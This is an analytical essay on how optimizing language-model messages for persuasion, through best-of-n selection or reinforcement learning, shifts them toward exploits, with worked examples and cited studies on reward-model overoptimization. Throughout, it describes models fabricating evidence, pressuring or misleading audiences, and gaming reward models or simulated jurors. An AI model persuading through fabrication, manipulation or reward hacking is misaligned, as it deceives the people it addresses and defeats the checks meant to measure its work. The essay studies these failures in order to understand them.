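# How the Character of Persuasive Messages Changes with Optimization Strength

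## What it means to optimize a message for persuasion

Persuasion means influencing what people believe or do. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can try to persuade people on almost any topic. Researchers measure their success by asking people how far they agree with a statement before and after they read a message or talk with the model. Measuring this change also makes it possible to optimize messages to increase it. Some methods only pick the best of a few drafts, while others repeatedly retrain the model on messages that changed people's minds. The worry is that stronger optimization makes messages rely less on good arguments and more on invented facts, pressure and other tricks.

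Suppose a residents' group wants its town to close the high street to cars on Saturdays. The group asks a language model for a 200-word appeal, and the first attempt is passable. The group can get a better one in two ways.

The simplest way is to ask the model for 12 drafts and send the best, ranking them by a number called the *persuasion score*. The group could measure this score by showing each draft to a few hundred residents and recording how many points their support moved on a 100-point scale, but it would have to pay for that again with every batch. The usual substitute is a *reward model*, a second model trained on earlier messages and the opinion changes that followed them to predict the score of a new draft. Sending the top scorer among n drafts is called *best-of-n*. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used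 best-of-n in a chatbot that talked politics with British adults. They trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the person's opinion, then had it choose every reply from 12 candidates in one study and 20 in another.

The more compute-intensive method is *reinforcement learning* (RL). The model repeatedly writes many appeals, each appeal gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring messages more likely. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models this way for 100 steps to act as prosecutors in games built from the records of London's Old Bailey criminal court. Another language model played the juror. The reward was μ₃ − μ₀, the juror's stated probability of conviction after three exchanges minus the probability at the start,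 plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

Both methods start from a *base model*, the language model before any optimization for persuasion. They differ in *optimization strength*, or how far they push toward high scores. The obvious measure of strength is n for best-of-n and the number of training steps for RL. These measures can't be converted into each other, so comparisons also use the score gained or the KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how far the distribution of messages has moved from the base model's. With best-of-12, the residents receive an appeal that the base model could have written on a lucky first try, whereas a long RL run can produce appeals that the base model would almost never write.

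### Two claims that can fail separately

The worry about stronger optimization contains two claims. The first is that weak selection mostly rewards argument quality, so the most persuasive of a dozen ordinary drafts tends to be the one with the best reasons. The second is that under strong optimization, messages start to persuade mainly through exploits instead.

The claim about weak selection fails if the base model's drafts differ mainly in something other than their reasons. If four of the residents' 12 drafts contain a made-up accident figure, and made-up figures persuade, best-of-12 will tend to pick a fabrication, even though most people would call that selection mild. The claim about strong pressure fails if good reasons keep persuading, so that a heavily trained model argues better. It also fails if exploits rise a little with every increase in pressure, with no change of regime.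 An experiment could show fabrication rising from best-of-2 onward, which would refute the claim about weak selection but leave open what happens under heavy training.

One reasonable definition of "dominated by exploits" is that exploits account for more of the gain in score over the base model than reasons do. Under this definition, counting fabrications at two optimization strengths is not enough to tell whether exploits dominate, because the number of fabrications can grow without making the messages more persuasive.

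### Good reasons and exploits

*Argument quality* is the degree to which a message's reasons are true, relevant to its conclusion and sufficient to support it. This definition adapts a standard from informal logic, the study of everyday reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, many systems in that field require premises to be acceptable (true, or reasonable where truth is hard to establish), relevant (they give the conclusion some support) and sufficient (they give it enough). An appeal does well by this standard if it cites the town's real count of injuries on the high street, shows that most of them happen on Saturdays, and answers the shopkeepers' objection about deliveries.

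An argument's persuasive force is separate from its logical cogency. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 103 datasets of rated arguments, using a taxonomy that distinguishes cogency from rhetorical effectiveness, the power of an argument over a particular audience. Effectiveness includes clear style, appropriate tone, good organization, the author's credibility and emotional appeal. Dataset builders were particularly interested in it, probably in part because online debate forums supply ready-made ratings of what persuaded people. A score labelled "argument quality" may therefore measure persuasiveness, in which case using it to test the claim about weak selection would be circular. Raters also tend to agree only moderately on how good an argument is, even when they try to judge the same thing.

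An *audience exploit* is a feature that actually changes minds without giving a good reason. The high-street appeal would contain one if it cited a nonexistent study in which Saturday closures cut asthma by a third, and residents believed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar idea to Battersby and Bailin, who see fallacies as patterns of argument with more persuasive power than their value as evidence merits. Clear wording fits the definition awkwardly because it adds no reason, but it helps readers weigh the reasons already there, and calling it an exploit would make the term useless.

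The boundary matters when researchers count persuasion strategies. Wei and colleagues sort 42 strategies into 31 "aligned" and 11 "misaligned" ones. The misaligned group covers distortion, such as fabricating evidence, and coercion, such as dictating what probability the juror should hold. But the aligned group includes time pressure, creating a sense of shortage, and priming, which uses small cues that people often don't notice. All three can persuade someone without giving them a reason. Counting only misaligned strategies therefore captures the crudest ways of exploiting an audience but can miss the others.

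A *scorer exploit* raises the predicted persuasion score but does not persuade the real audience. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) reports a good candidate. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes it. One reply in each pair had earned that credit and the other had not. Eight language models judged whether each reply would change the poster's mind. Replies with vocabulary unlike the original post's did better with people (an odds ratio of 1.15, where 1 means no association) and worse with the models (0.91). If such a model ranked the residents' drafts, an appeal that reused its readers' words would score higher, even though replies that reused the poster's words were less likely to persuade people on the forum.

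The evidence is correlational, and the models were general-purpose ones following a prompt, so a reward model trained on measured opinion change could do better. Still, the disagreement went well beyond one feature. Agreement between the models and the posters, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, where 1 is perfect, and the models were wrong on 41 to 46 percent of judgments. They agreed with one another much more than with people, so a panel of several models would probably make the same kinds of mistakes. People and models did agree on the coarsest cues, with both favouring longer replies and replies with links.

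### The two gaps

Each kind of exploit lives in its own gap. Suppose the reward model predicts that the winning appeal will raise support by 9 points, and that support among actual residents rises by 6. Suppose also that a version cut down to its true and relevant reasons would have raised it by 4. The prediction then breaks up as

9 = 4 (good reasons) + 2 (audience exploits) + 3 (prediction beyond the real effect).

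The 3 points are the gap between predicted and real persuasion, which both scorer exploits and ordinary prediction error can cause. The 2 points are the gap between real persuasion and persuasion by good reasons. These figures are invented. The 4 is by far the hardest to measure, because someone has to decide which reasons are good and then test the stripped version on fresh readers.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, draw nearly the same distinctions for models that answer questions and write programs. They separate the correctness that developers want, the approval that human evaluators give under time limits, and the automatic proxy for that approval used in training. In their account, fooling only the proxy is less harmful, because people who see the bad output can reject it. It is also easier, because the model gets its feedback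 from the proxy and never from the people. Likewise, an appeal full of scorer exploits fails to persuade the residents, while one full of audience exploits succeeds. Correctness is easier to check in their setting, where programs can be run against tests, than in persuasion, where a question such as Saturday traffic has no answer key.

The source of the score determines which problems can arise. If the group measures real opinion change for every draft, prediction error shrinks to sampling noise, and only audience exploits remain a concern. If a simulated audience supplies the score, both problems are possible. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary language model playing the listener shifted toward a naive persuader by 0.076, while a listener they built around an explicit network of beliefs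 moved 0.069 the other way. They warn that studying a listener that does not update as people do reveals only artifacts of the simulator, which they liken to reward hacking. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports mixed results for six models, with some promise only when each simulated person started from the initial belief of a real counterpart.

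Weak and strong optimization methods are harder to compare when they also have different objectives. An RL run against a simulated juror and a best-of-12 choice guided by data from real voters differ in both strength and objective, and either difference could explain a change in the messages.

### True exploits and honest errors

Accurate statements can mislead through selection and framing, so a fact-checker can't find every exploit by counting lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the case of a surgeon who describes an operation as having a 90 percent survival rate instead of a 10 percent fatality rate. The two figures are equivalent, yet some evidence suggests that more patients choose the operation when they hear the first. Philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who exploits this is manipulating anyone, but the choice of wording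 gives patients no additional reason to have the operation.

Messages that are true but selective can have a large effect. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* describes work by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand on Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines. Unflagged content that encouraged scepticism, such as a factual article about a rare death after vaccination, had 46 times the effect of posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false. This figure compares total effects across the platform, so it reflects how many people saw each kind of post as well as how strongly each kind moved them. In the high-street appeal, the equivalent would be a true and vivid account of one child's injury that leaves out the fact that injuries had been falling for years.

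A false claim does not prove trickery either. A draft may repeat an outdated traffic count because the model has the number wrong. Wei and colleagues distinguish deception, where a model recognizes that a claim lacks support and presents it anyway, from hallucination, where it fails to recognize this. The distinction describes the model that wrote the draft more than the effect of optimization. If drafts with wrong but dramatic numbers repeatedly win the ranking, selection concentrates those numbers, and an honest error in one message can become a systematic exploit across thousands, even if no draft was meant to deceive. Accuracy ratings like those Hackenburg and colleagues obtained for 466,769 claims would register the errors without showing their cause, and would rate the story of the injured child as fully accurate.

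### Armstrong's siren worlds

The idea that heavier search favours things that only look good is older than current language models. Stuart Armstrong described it in an online essay about choosing between possible futures, *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*. In his thought experiment, an AI designs whole future worlds and shows them to human inspectors for approval. A malicious AI could design a "siren world" that inspectors would find irresistible but that is terrible in the parts they don't check. Armstrong then argues that siren worlds can turn up without a malicious AI, because a search through every possible world will come across them if they are possible at all.

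On this account, "marketing worlds" would be more common. These hide no particular evil but are built entirely to impress the inspector. In a world that is good to live in, little effort goes into appearing good, so it will rank below a world built for appearances. Adding checks does not help much, since the search then favours whatever passes those checks too. This is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

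Armstrong's remedy is to search fewer worlds. A thousand random worlds are very unlikely to include a marketing world, but they are also very unlikely to include a good one. Armstrong guesses that finding a good one might take a trillion. A larger search improves the options but raises the risk. Armstrong also suggests picking at random among all the worlds that seem acceptable, or stopping at the first acceptable one.

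If drafts replace worlds and a persuasion score replaces the inspectors, the result is roughly the pair of claims about weak and strong pressure. Best-of-n resembles the search, while RL is closer to the designer because it changes what gets written. However, the essay is a thought experiment, and its case for light search relies on the assumption that deceptive options are rare. If one draft in a thousand contains a persuasive fabrication, the chance that a batch of 12 includes any is about 1.2 percent, against 63 percent for a batch of a thousand. If one draft in three contains one, the chance for a batch of 12 rises to about 99 percent.

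The second case may fit language models better. The small models that Wei and colleagues tested already fabricated about one claim per game against a sceptical juror before any RL. When drafts come from models like these, light selection avoids fabrication only if the honest drafts happen to score higher.

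## How best-of-n and reinforcement learning change the mix of messages

Best-of-n changes only which drafts get sent, not the base model. If the residents' group sent the best of 12 independent drafts every week, high-scoring kinds of draft would appear more often among its sent appeals than in the base model's raw output, and low-scoring kinds less often. The size of those shifts determines whether the messages change character.

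Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work out the shift exactly. Write F(x) for the chance that a fresh draft scores no higher than draft x, and F⁻(x) for the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two drafts tie, x wins with probability

F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that nothing in the batch beats x, and the second is the chance that everything in it falls short of x. Best-of-n makes bad drafts rarer by a much larger factor than it makes good drafts more common. With n = 12, a draft from the bottom half of the distribution can win only if all 12 drafts come from the bottom half, which happens once in 4,096 batches. A good draft has to be in the batch before it can win, and the chance of drawing it in n tries is at most n times the chance of drawing it in one. Best-of-12 can therefore raise the chance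 of a one-in-a-million appeal to at most 12 in a million.

The KL divergence is the average, over all the winners, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely best-of-n has made each one. The standard formula is log n − (n−1)/n, which gives 1.57 nats at n = 12, 2.05 at n = 20 and 3.62 at n = 100. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which researchers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, for which the KL divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n gets. For 200-word appeals the formula is close to exact, since a model hardly ever writes the same 200 words twice.

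If draft scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 12 lies on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean draft, the best of 100 lies 2.51 above, and the best of 10,000 lies 3.85 above. Doubling best-of-12's gain takes roughly 90 times as many drafts. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that when scores are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, no method can gain more than σ√(2·KL). Best-of-12 has a KL of 1.57 nats, which puts the ceiling at 1.77 standard deviations, so it already achieves most of the gain possible at that KL. They also found that this simple model of picking among normal draws fitted their experiments well, but their prompts were general requests, such as for code and mathematics, and persuasion scores could be distributed differently.

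### A rare exploit with a large payoff

Suppose a draft's quality, meaning the amount its reasons add to its score, is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One draft in a hundred also contains an invented clincher, such as a hospital study that does not exist, and the clincher adds 3 to the score regardless of the draft's quality. The one-in-a-hundred rate and the 3 points are made up, but everything else is calculated from them.

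| Drafts (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Winners with the clincher | Average quality of winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 12 | 1.57 | 10% | 1.49 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 49% | 1.63 |
| 300 | 4.71 | 79% | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 96% | 1.63 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 99.9% | 2.51 |

At n = 12, the clincher's share of selected messages is already close to its limit of 12 percent. Only about 11 percent of batches contain a clincher, and it is selected in nine out of ten of those. Light selection therefore keeps the messages mostly clean here because the clincher is rare, even though best-of-12 is bad at rejecting it.

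The last column shows that the winner's quality falls between 100 and 300 drafts. A residents' group that tracked only the score would miss this, because the score keeps rising. With 100 drafts, about half the winners are honest ones that beat nearly a hundred others on the strength of their reasons. With 300, the winner is usually the best of the three or so drafts that contain the clincher, and the best of three is not very good. Quality recovers only when the batch is large enough for the winner to be the best of many drafts with the clincher.

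We defined "dominated by exploits" earlier to mean that exploits account for more of the gain in score than reasons do. At n = 100, the clincher contributes 1.43 points of the gain and quality contributes 1.63. At n = 300, the clincher contributes 2.33 and quality 1.45, so exploits begin to dominate somewhere between n = 100 and n = 300.

### A common exploit with a small payoff

If 30 percent of the drafts instead contain a weaker exploit worth 1 point, such as a single anecdote presented as the typical case, best-of-2 raises the exploit's share of selected messages to 41 percent, best-of-12 to 67 percent and best-of-100 to 84 percent. Even best-of-2, the mildest possible selection, makes the messages noticeably worse, so there is no initial range in which selection is safe.

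At n = 12, two thirds of the messages contain the anecdote, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the gain in score. The rest comes from better reasons, so exploits do not dominate in the sense used above.

These examples use the same selection rule and differ only in how often the exploit occurs and how much it raises the score. The effect of light pressure therefore depends on the base model's drafts at least as much as on n. The small models that Wei and colleagues tested tended to fabricate even before training, so they look more like the second example.

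### Whether good reasons run out

The shape of the quality distribution also matters, especially at its upper end. A normal distribution thins out so fast there that few drafts score 5 on quality alone, and almost all drafts that score 5 get part of their score from the clincher. That proportion is even larger at higher scores.

The clincher would matter less if the distribution of quality had a fatter tail. Suppose quality were exponentially distributed, again with standard deviation 1. A draft with the clincher would then be e³, or about 20, times as likely as one without it to beat any given score above 3. The clincher's share among winners would level off at 17 percent, however many drafts were sampled. If the tail were heavier still, with a few truly brilliant arguments, the share would eventually fall back toward 1 percent as the number of drafts grew, because 3 points would make little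 difference among the very highest scores.

In the opposite case, which is perhaps the most realistic one for persuasion, the town's fixed set of facts limits how high an honest appeal can score. If no honest draft can score above 2, then every draft above 2 contains an exploit, and a large enough search is certain to end with one. This takes less optimization when the case is weak, because the good reasons run out sooner. On this view, residents have more to fear from heavy optimization if Saturday closures are a mediocre idea.

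### Reinforcement learning as reweighting

RL changes the model itself. A common version rewards the model for its score and charges it for moving away from the base model: it maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, and Beirami and colleagues both give the known solution to this problem,

π(x) ∝ π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β).

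Here π₀(x) is the base model's probability of writing message x, r(x) is the message's score, π(x) is its new probability, and ∝ means the right-hand side must be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A small β means a weak penalty for departing from the base model, and so strong optimization. One extra point of score multiplies a message's probability relative to other messages by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 55 at β = 0.25.

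In the rare-exploit example, the clincher is worth 3 points, so its odds rise by a factor of exp(3/β). Its share of messages rises from 1 percent to 17 percent at β = 1, 80 percent at β = 0.5 and 99.9 percent at β = 0.25. Average quality also rises, to 1, 2 and 4 standard deviations respectively. Best-of-n would need well over 10,000 drafts to reach 4 standard deviations, even if it selected on quality alone.

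Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the drafts, whereas the formula above uses the scores themselves. Double the clincher's payoff from 3 to 6 and best-of-12 barely responds, since the clincher already wins most of the batches it appears in; its share can't exceed the 11.4 percent of batches that contain one. At β = 1, the same change takes its share from 17 to 80 percent. RL is therefore much more sensitive to an exploit whose payoff is huge, or to a reward model that wildly overrates something. (Some RL algorithms rescale the scores within each group of messages, which softens this.)

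For the same reason, two methods with the same KL divergence can produce messages of different character. At β of about 0.8, the RL optimum has a KL divergence of 1.57 nats, the same as best-of-12. The clincher appears in 30 percent of the RL messages, against 10 percent for best-of-12, and the average quality of the RL messages is lower, at 1.25 against 1.49. In the common-exploit example, the exploit's share at that divergence is almost the same under both methods, at 68 and 67 percent. The methods differ most when an exploit is rare and has a high reward, because the n-times limit restricts how much best-of-n can increase its share.

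Aminian and colleagues analyse soft best-of-n, a method that combines best-of-n and reinforcement learning (RL). It draws n drafts and picks one at random, with weights that grow exponentially with the score. The method becomes ordinary best-of-n when the weights are extreme, and approaches the RL formula when the weights are moderate and n grows large.

In the one careful test among these sources, training runs did not reach the formula's optimum. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) describes 18 runs of 400 steps in which the researchers edited a reward model to give higher scores to certain kinds of formatting, then measured how much more of it the language model produced. Under the formula, halving β should have doubled the final response, but it raised the response by only a little under 40 percent. The researchers suspect that something in training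 acts like an extra penalty for moving away from the base model. In the first 30 steps, β made almost no difference to the speed of change, so for a short run the number of steps is a better guide to optimization strength than β. The percentages in the worked example are best read as what a given β permits, and an actual run would probably fall short of them.

### Why repeated updates compound

Best-of-n always draws from the same base model, so the clincher's chance of appearing in any one draft stays the same however many weeks the group continues. In RL, each update changes the model that writes the next batch. Suppose each update multiplies every message's weight by exp(0.1·r). The clincher's odds then grow by a factor of 1.35 with each update, and these increases compound. The clincher reaches 10 percent of messages after about 8 updates, half after about 15 and 90 percent after about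 23. After 10, 20 and 40 updates, this idealized run exactly matches the distributions that the formula gives for β = 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

Rarity protects much less against an exploit when updates compound. If an exploit appears once in a million drafts, best-of-n needs at least 500,000 drafts to send it half the time. The idealized updates reach the same rate in about 46 steps, only three times as many as for an exploit that starts at 1 percent.

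The calculation assumes that the model produces every possible message in the right proportion at every step, but real runs only sample from these messages. In an experiment described below, a full run of 100 updates used 12,800 responses. A one-in-a-million behaviour has about a 1.3 percent chance of appearing at least once in that many responses, and a behaviour that never appears gets no reward.

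The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an effort to make Beam, a language model, decline questions it couldn't answer. Beam rarely declined anything, so before RL its developers fine-tuned it on a set of examples in which two thirds of the responses were refusals to guess. They also discarded questions on which all 16 sampled answers earned the same reward, because the model learns nothing when the rewards don't differ. By contrast, an earlier version of the reward gave extra credit for confident correct answers, and the judge inferred confidence from the wording. The model learned to exploit this without needing any rare behaviour, because hedged and confident phrasings are both common in ordinary output.

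RL can also make combinations common that are too rare for best-of-n to find often. Suppose there are two different clinchers, each worth 3 points, that occur independently in 1 percent of drafts each. Both appear together in one draft in 10,000, so best-of-12 sends such a draft at most 0.12 percent of the time. RL reinforces drafts that have either clincher, which makes each more common, and so the two appear together more often. At β = 0.5, both are in 64 percent of messages. With five or six such ingredients, the trained model's typical message is one that the base model would almost never produce, even though each ingredient already appeared in some of the base model's drafts.

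Best-of-n has a modest version of this power when it selects each reply separately, as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbot. With 12 candidates for each of three replies, selection can make a particular conversation up to 12³, or 1,728, times as likely. If the rare clincher is equally available at each turn, about 27 percent of three-reply conversations will contain it at least once, compared with 3 percent without selection.

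### Rejection fine-tuning

In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes several drafts for each of many prompts and is trained to imitate the highest-scoring ones. The process then repeats with the new model. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta used a form of this for Llama 2, training the model to imitate best-of-n winners.

The smallest case uses two drafts per prompt. If the model learns to imitate the winners perfectly, after one round it writes as best-of-2 would. In the second round, it picks the better of two drafts that are already winners, so the result matches best-of-4. After k rounds it matches best-of-2ᵏ, so no message can be more than 2ᵏ times as likely as it was at the start. After ten rounds that limit is 1,024, and in the rare-exploit example about 96 percent of messages contain the clincher. The ten rounds take 20 drafts per prompt in total, while a direct search would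 need 1,024 drafts for every message sent.

Rejection fine-tuning compounds, as RL does, but like best-of-n it depends only on which draft wins, not by how much. A draft that wins by 0.1 counts as much in training as one that wins by 10. In most RL, the second would count for more, and the model would also learn from the losing drafts.

Real models don't imitate perfectly, and the errors can go either way. A model may see too few examples of a rare winner to learn from it. It may also learn something broader than the examples, such as "cite a study", and apply it to topics where no winning draft did so, in which case the 2ᵏ limit no longer holds. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) notes that rejection fine-tuning is sometimes surprisingly competitive with RL on reasoning tasks, which suggests that repeated selection and imitation can produce much of RL's effect.

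### Exploits that spread without persuading anyone

The worked examples assume that an exploit spreads because it raises the score. It can also spread by keeping good company. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that a training update obeys the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For any trait that a reader could see in the text itself,

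change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s),

where s measures how much of the trait a message has and ω is the factor by which the update changed that message's probability. Nothing in the equation requires the trait to cause the higher reward. It only has to be more common in the messages that the update favoured.

The first test of the equation used a small artificial world with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, where everything could be calculated exactly. The reward depended on a hidden quality and ignored the trait. The trait rose when it was positively correlated with quality and fell when the correlation was negative. If no answer displayed the trait, it could not change. The second test trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a hint in each prompt, and varied how often the hint was right. Only correct answers were rewarded. The test tracked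 how strongly a wrong hint influenced the model's answer, and the equation's running estimate stayed close to the measured change.

This complicates the example of the residents, because the base model's bolder drafts might both answer the shopkeepers' objection directly and make up figures. If only the rebuttal persuades people, selection will still make invented figures more common in the winning appeals, because the same drafts contain both. Best-of-n does this as readily as RL, since it also favours some messages over others. The figures would not be an audience exploit, because the appeal would persuade just as well without them.

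By the same equation, a trait's growth depends on how common it already is. An update that multiplies the clincher's odds by 1.35 adds about a third of a percentage point when the clincher is in 1 percent of messages, and more than 7 points when it is in half of them. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post on the research group Geodesic's work, illustrates such rich-get-richer dynamics with a toy model and argues for studying what a model is like before heavy RL begins.

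In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They want to make mostly qualitative arguments about these pressures testable, and they checked the framework on several RL pipelines. The online essay *Physics of RL* examines one possible pressure, the variety of the training tasks. It uses a toy model of reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to earn reward instead of simply doing the task, and its hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it takes over, and this threshold is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

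The idea also applies to persuasion, though the essay is not about that. A model can invent a study to support a position on parking, vaccines, school uniforms or anything else, so if it trains on a thousand topics, every one of them can reinforce the habit. A good reason for closing the high street, such as the fact about Saturday injuries, is rewarded only when that topic comes up. For honest persuasion to generalize in the same way, the model would have to learn a skill, such as finding the strongest objection and answering it. Best-of-n doesn't reinforce habits, because it carries nothing over from one batch to the next.

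### Gradual or sudden

The tilted formula makes it possible to say when a change will look abrupt. If an exploit starts at share p and adds a points to the score, the logarithm of its odds rises in a straight line as 1/β increases. Its share therefore follows an S-curve. It reaches one half when

1/β = log((1−p)/p)/a,

and it takes a further increase of 4.39/a in 1/β to get from 10 percent to 90 percent.

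A low base rate delays the change, and a high reward makes it steeper. The rare clincher appears in half of messages at 1/β = 1.53, and 1/β has to increase by 1.46 for its share to rise from 10 to 90 percent. The common anecdote reaches half earlier, at 0.85, but its rise is spread over a range three times as wide, so the change looks gradual. An exploit that appears once in a million drafts and adds 10 points would be in about 2 percent of messages at β = 1 and about 98 percent at β = 0.56. Anyone who tested the model at a few widely spaced strengths would see an abrupt switch, although the underlying curve is continuous.

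Averaging across topics hides sudden switches to fabrication. Different topics will have different exploits with different payoffs, and each topic may switch quickly at its own point, so fabrication seems to rise steadily when a hundred such curves are combined. A smooth average is therefore weak evidence that individual topics don't change suddenly.

Under RL, an exploit can also take off because the model happens to sample something it had not tried before, which the formula leaves out. If an exploit takes off because its odds have been compounding all along, repeated runs from the same base model should take off at about the same step. If it takes off because of a lucky sample, the step should vary a good deal between runs, and some runs may never take off. Best-of-n shows neither kind of takeoff. An occasional batch contains a clincher by luck, but over many batches the share rises smoothly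 with n.

### New strategies or old ones reweighted

The discussion so far treats optimization as a redistribution of what the base model can already write. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge* describes a disagreement among researchers about whether RL does more than that. Yue and colleagues argue that RL often makes a model better at solving problems in a few attempts without widening the range of problems it can solve given many attempts. Two other groups report that long training, or tasks built by combining simpler skills, can bring out behaviour that does not appear in extensive sampling from the base model.

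The usual test is to compare the base and RL-trained models at different numbers of attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports such a comparison for Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. RL made the model more reliable but less varied. It raised the share of problems the model solved in one attempt by 2.1 points, but lowered the share it solved within 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 percent.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found a similar pattern in the queries of models that search for information. About one in six of the RL model's query sequences matched one that the base model had produced for the same problem, compared with about one in 43 for a model fine-tuned by imitation. RL mostly seemed to shift probability toward the base model's strategies that led to right answers.

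*KARL* (2026), by contrast, argues that RL taught its agent something new. The agent was trained from the model GLM 4.5 Air to answer questions by searching. After three rounds of training, its single attempt was as good as the best of 8 from the base model, and its best of 2 beat the base model's best of 16. The paper reasons that sharpening alone should leave the best of many attempts largely unchanged.

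Sixteen attempts are too few to establish that. A solution that the base model finds once in 200 tries will be missing from about 92 percent of sets of 16, and RL can easily make it 50 times more likely. The result does show that RL can do much more than a small best-of-n search over the same base model. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) divides the cases more usefully, separating the amplification of rare behaviour that the model can already reach from discovery, which changes what the model can reach and depends on something besides the reward, such as search, interaction or new information. An RL run in which a model argues with a responsive audience involves interaction, so discovery is possible there.

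The dispute matters less for persuasion than for mathematics, because models need no new ability to invent a statistic or pressure a reader. If training makes a model always send a message that the base model would write once in 10,000 tries, that message is also effectively new to the people who receive it. The dispute does matter for forecasting. If RL mainly reweights, the residents could learn a lot about a trained model in advance by drawing 10,000 drafts from the base model, scoring them and reading the top 20. That sample would not include exploits built from several rare ingredients, or any that are discovered during training.

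## What reward-model overoptimization curves show

The examples in the last section assumed that every draft's score was accurate. In practice, the score usually comes from a reward model, and it becomes a less reliable sign of quality as a method optimizes harder for it. Several research groups have measured this by plotting the actual quality of a model's output against the amount of optimization. The curve usually rises, levels off and then falls. None of these experiments studied persuasion, so applying their results to it requires some care.

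### The gold-model experiments

Most later work starts from the curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings would have cost too much at the scale the researchers needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to predict the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and learned from up to 90,000 examples. The researchers then optimized a language model's answers to general instructions against each proxy, using best-of-n and RL, and scored the results with the gold model.

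The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score over the base model. For best-of-n, the results fitted

R = d(α − βd),

and for RL they fitted

R = d(α − β log d).

α sets how fast the gain builds up, and β sets how much the proxy's mistakes reduce it as optimization continues. Each method has its own values, and larger proxies had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using batches of up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they tested it on batches of up to 60,000. The RL formula is less reliable for light training because its slope is infinite at d = 0, where it probably fails.

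The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The RL curve has slope α − β log d − β, so it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 drafts.

| Drafts (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 32% |
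| 12 | 1.57 | 0.94 | 75% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.18 | 94% |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 1.25 | 100% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 1.16 | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 1.02 | 81% |

Best-of-12 gets three quarters of the maximum gain with less than a hundredth of the drafts needed to reach that maximum. Ranking too many drafts does little harm here, because the residents would have to rank about 3.4 million before the winner was as poor as the winner of 12.

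A worse reward model changes this. If β is 0.4, the gain peaks at d = 1.25, which best-of-12 already reaches, and it has disappeared by 1,400 drafts. The residents therefore can't tell from n alone whether twelve drafts is mild optimization or the point beyond which more optimization reduces the gain.

The RL peak is harder to locate because α/β appears in an exponent, so a small error in the fitted values could move it a long way. Raising that ratio from 2.5 to 3 moves the RL peak from 20 nats to 55, but the best-of-n peak only from about 1.6 nats to 2.25.

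### Comparing best-of-n with RL

In these experiments, RL used far more KL than best-of-n before the answers improved, and also before they got worse. Best-of-n's KL grows roughly with log n. RL's updates compound, and its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

KL also increases with changes that have nothing to do with the score. Suppose a trained model opens every appeal with a greeting that the base model used once in a thousand drafts. If nothing else changes, the greeting adds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is more than best-of-1,000 produces, without making the appeals more persuasive. Putting the misleading anecdote from the common-exploit example into every message adds only log(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, which is less than best-of-12 produces. For reasons like this, Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a good measure of optimization within one method but not across methods.

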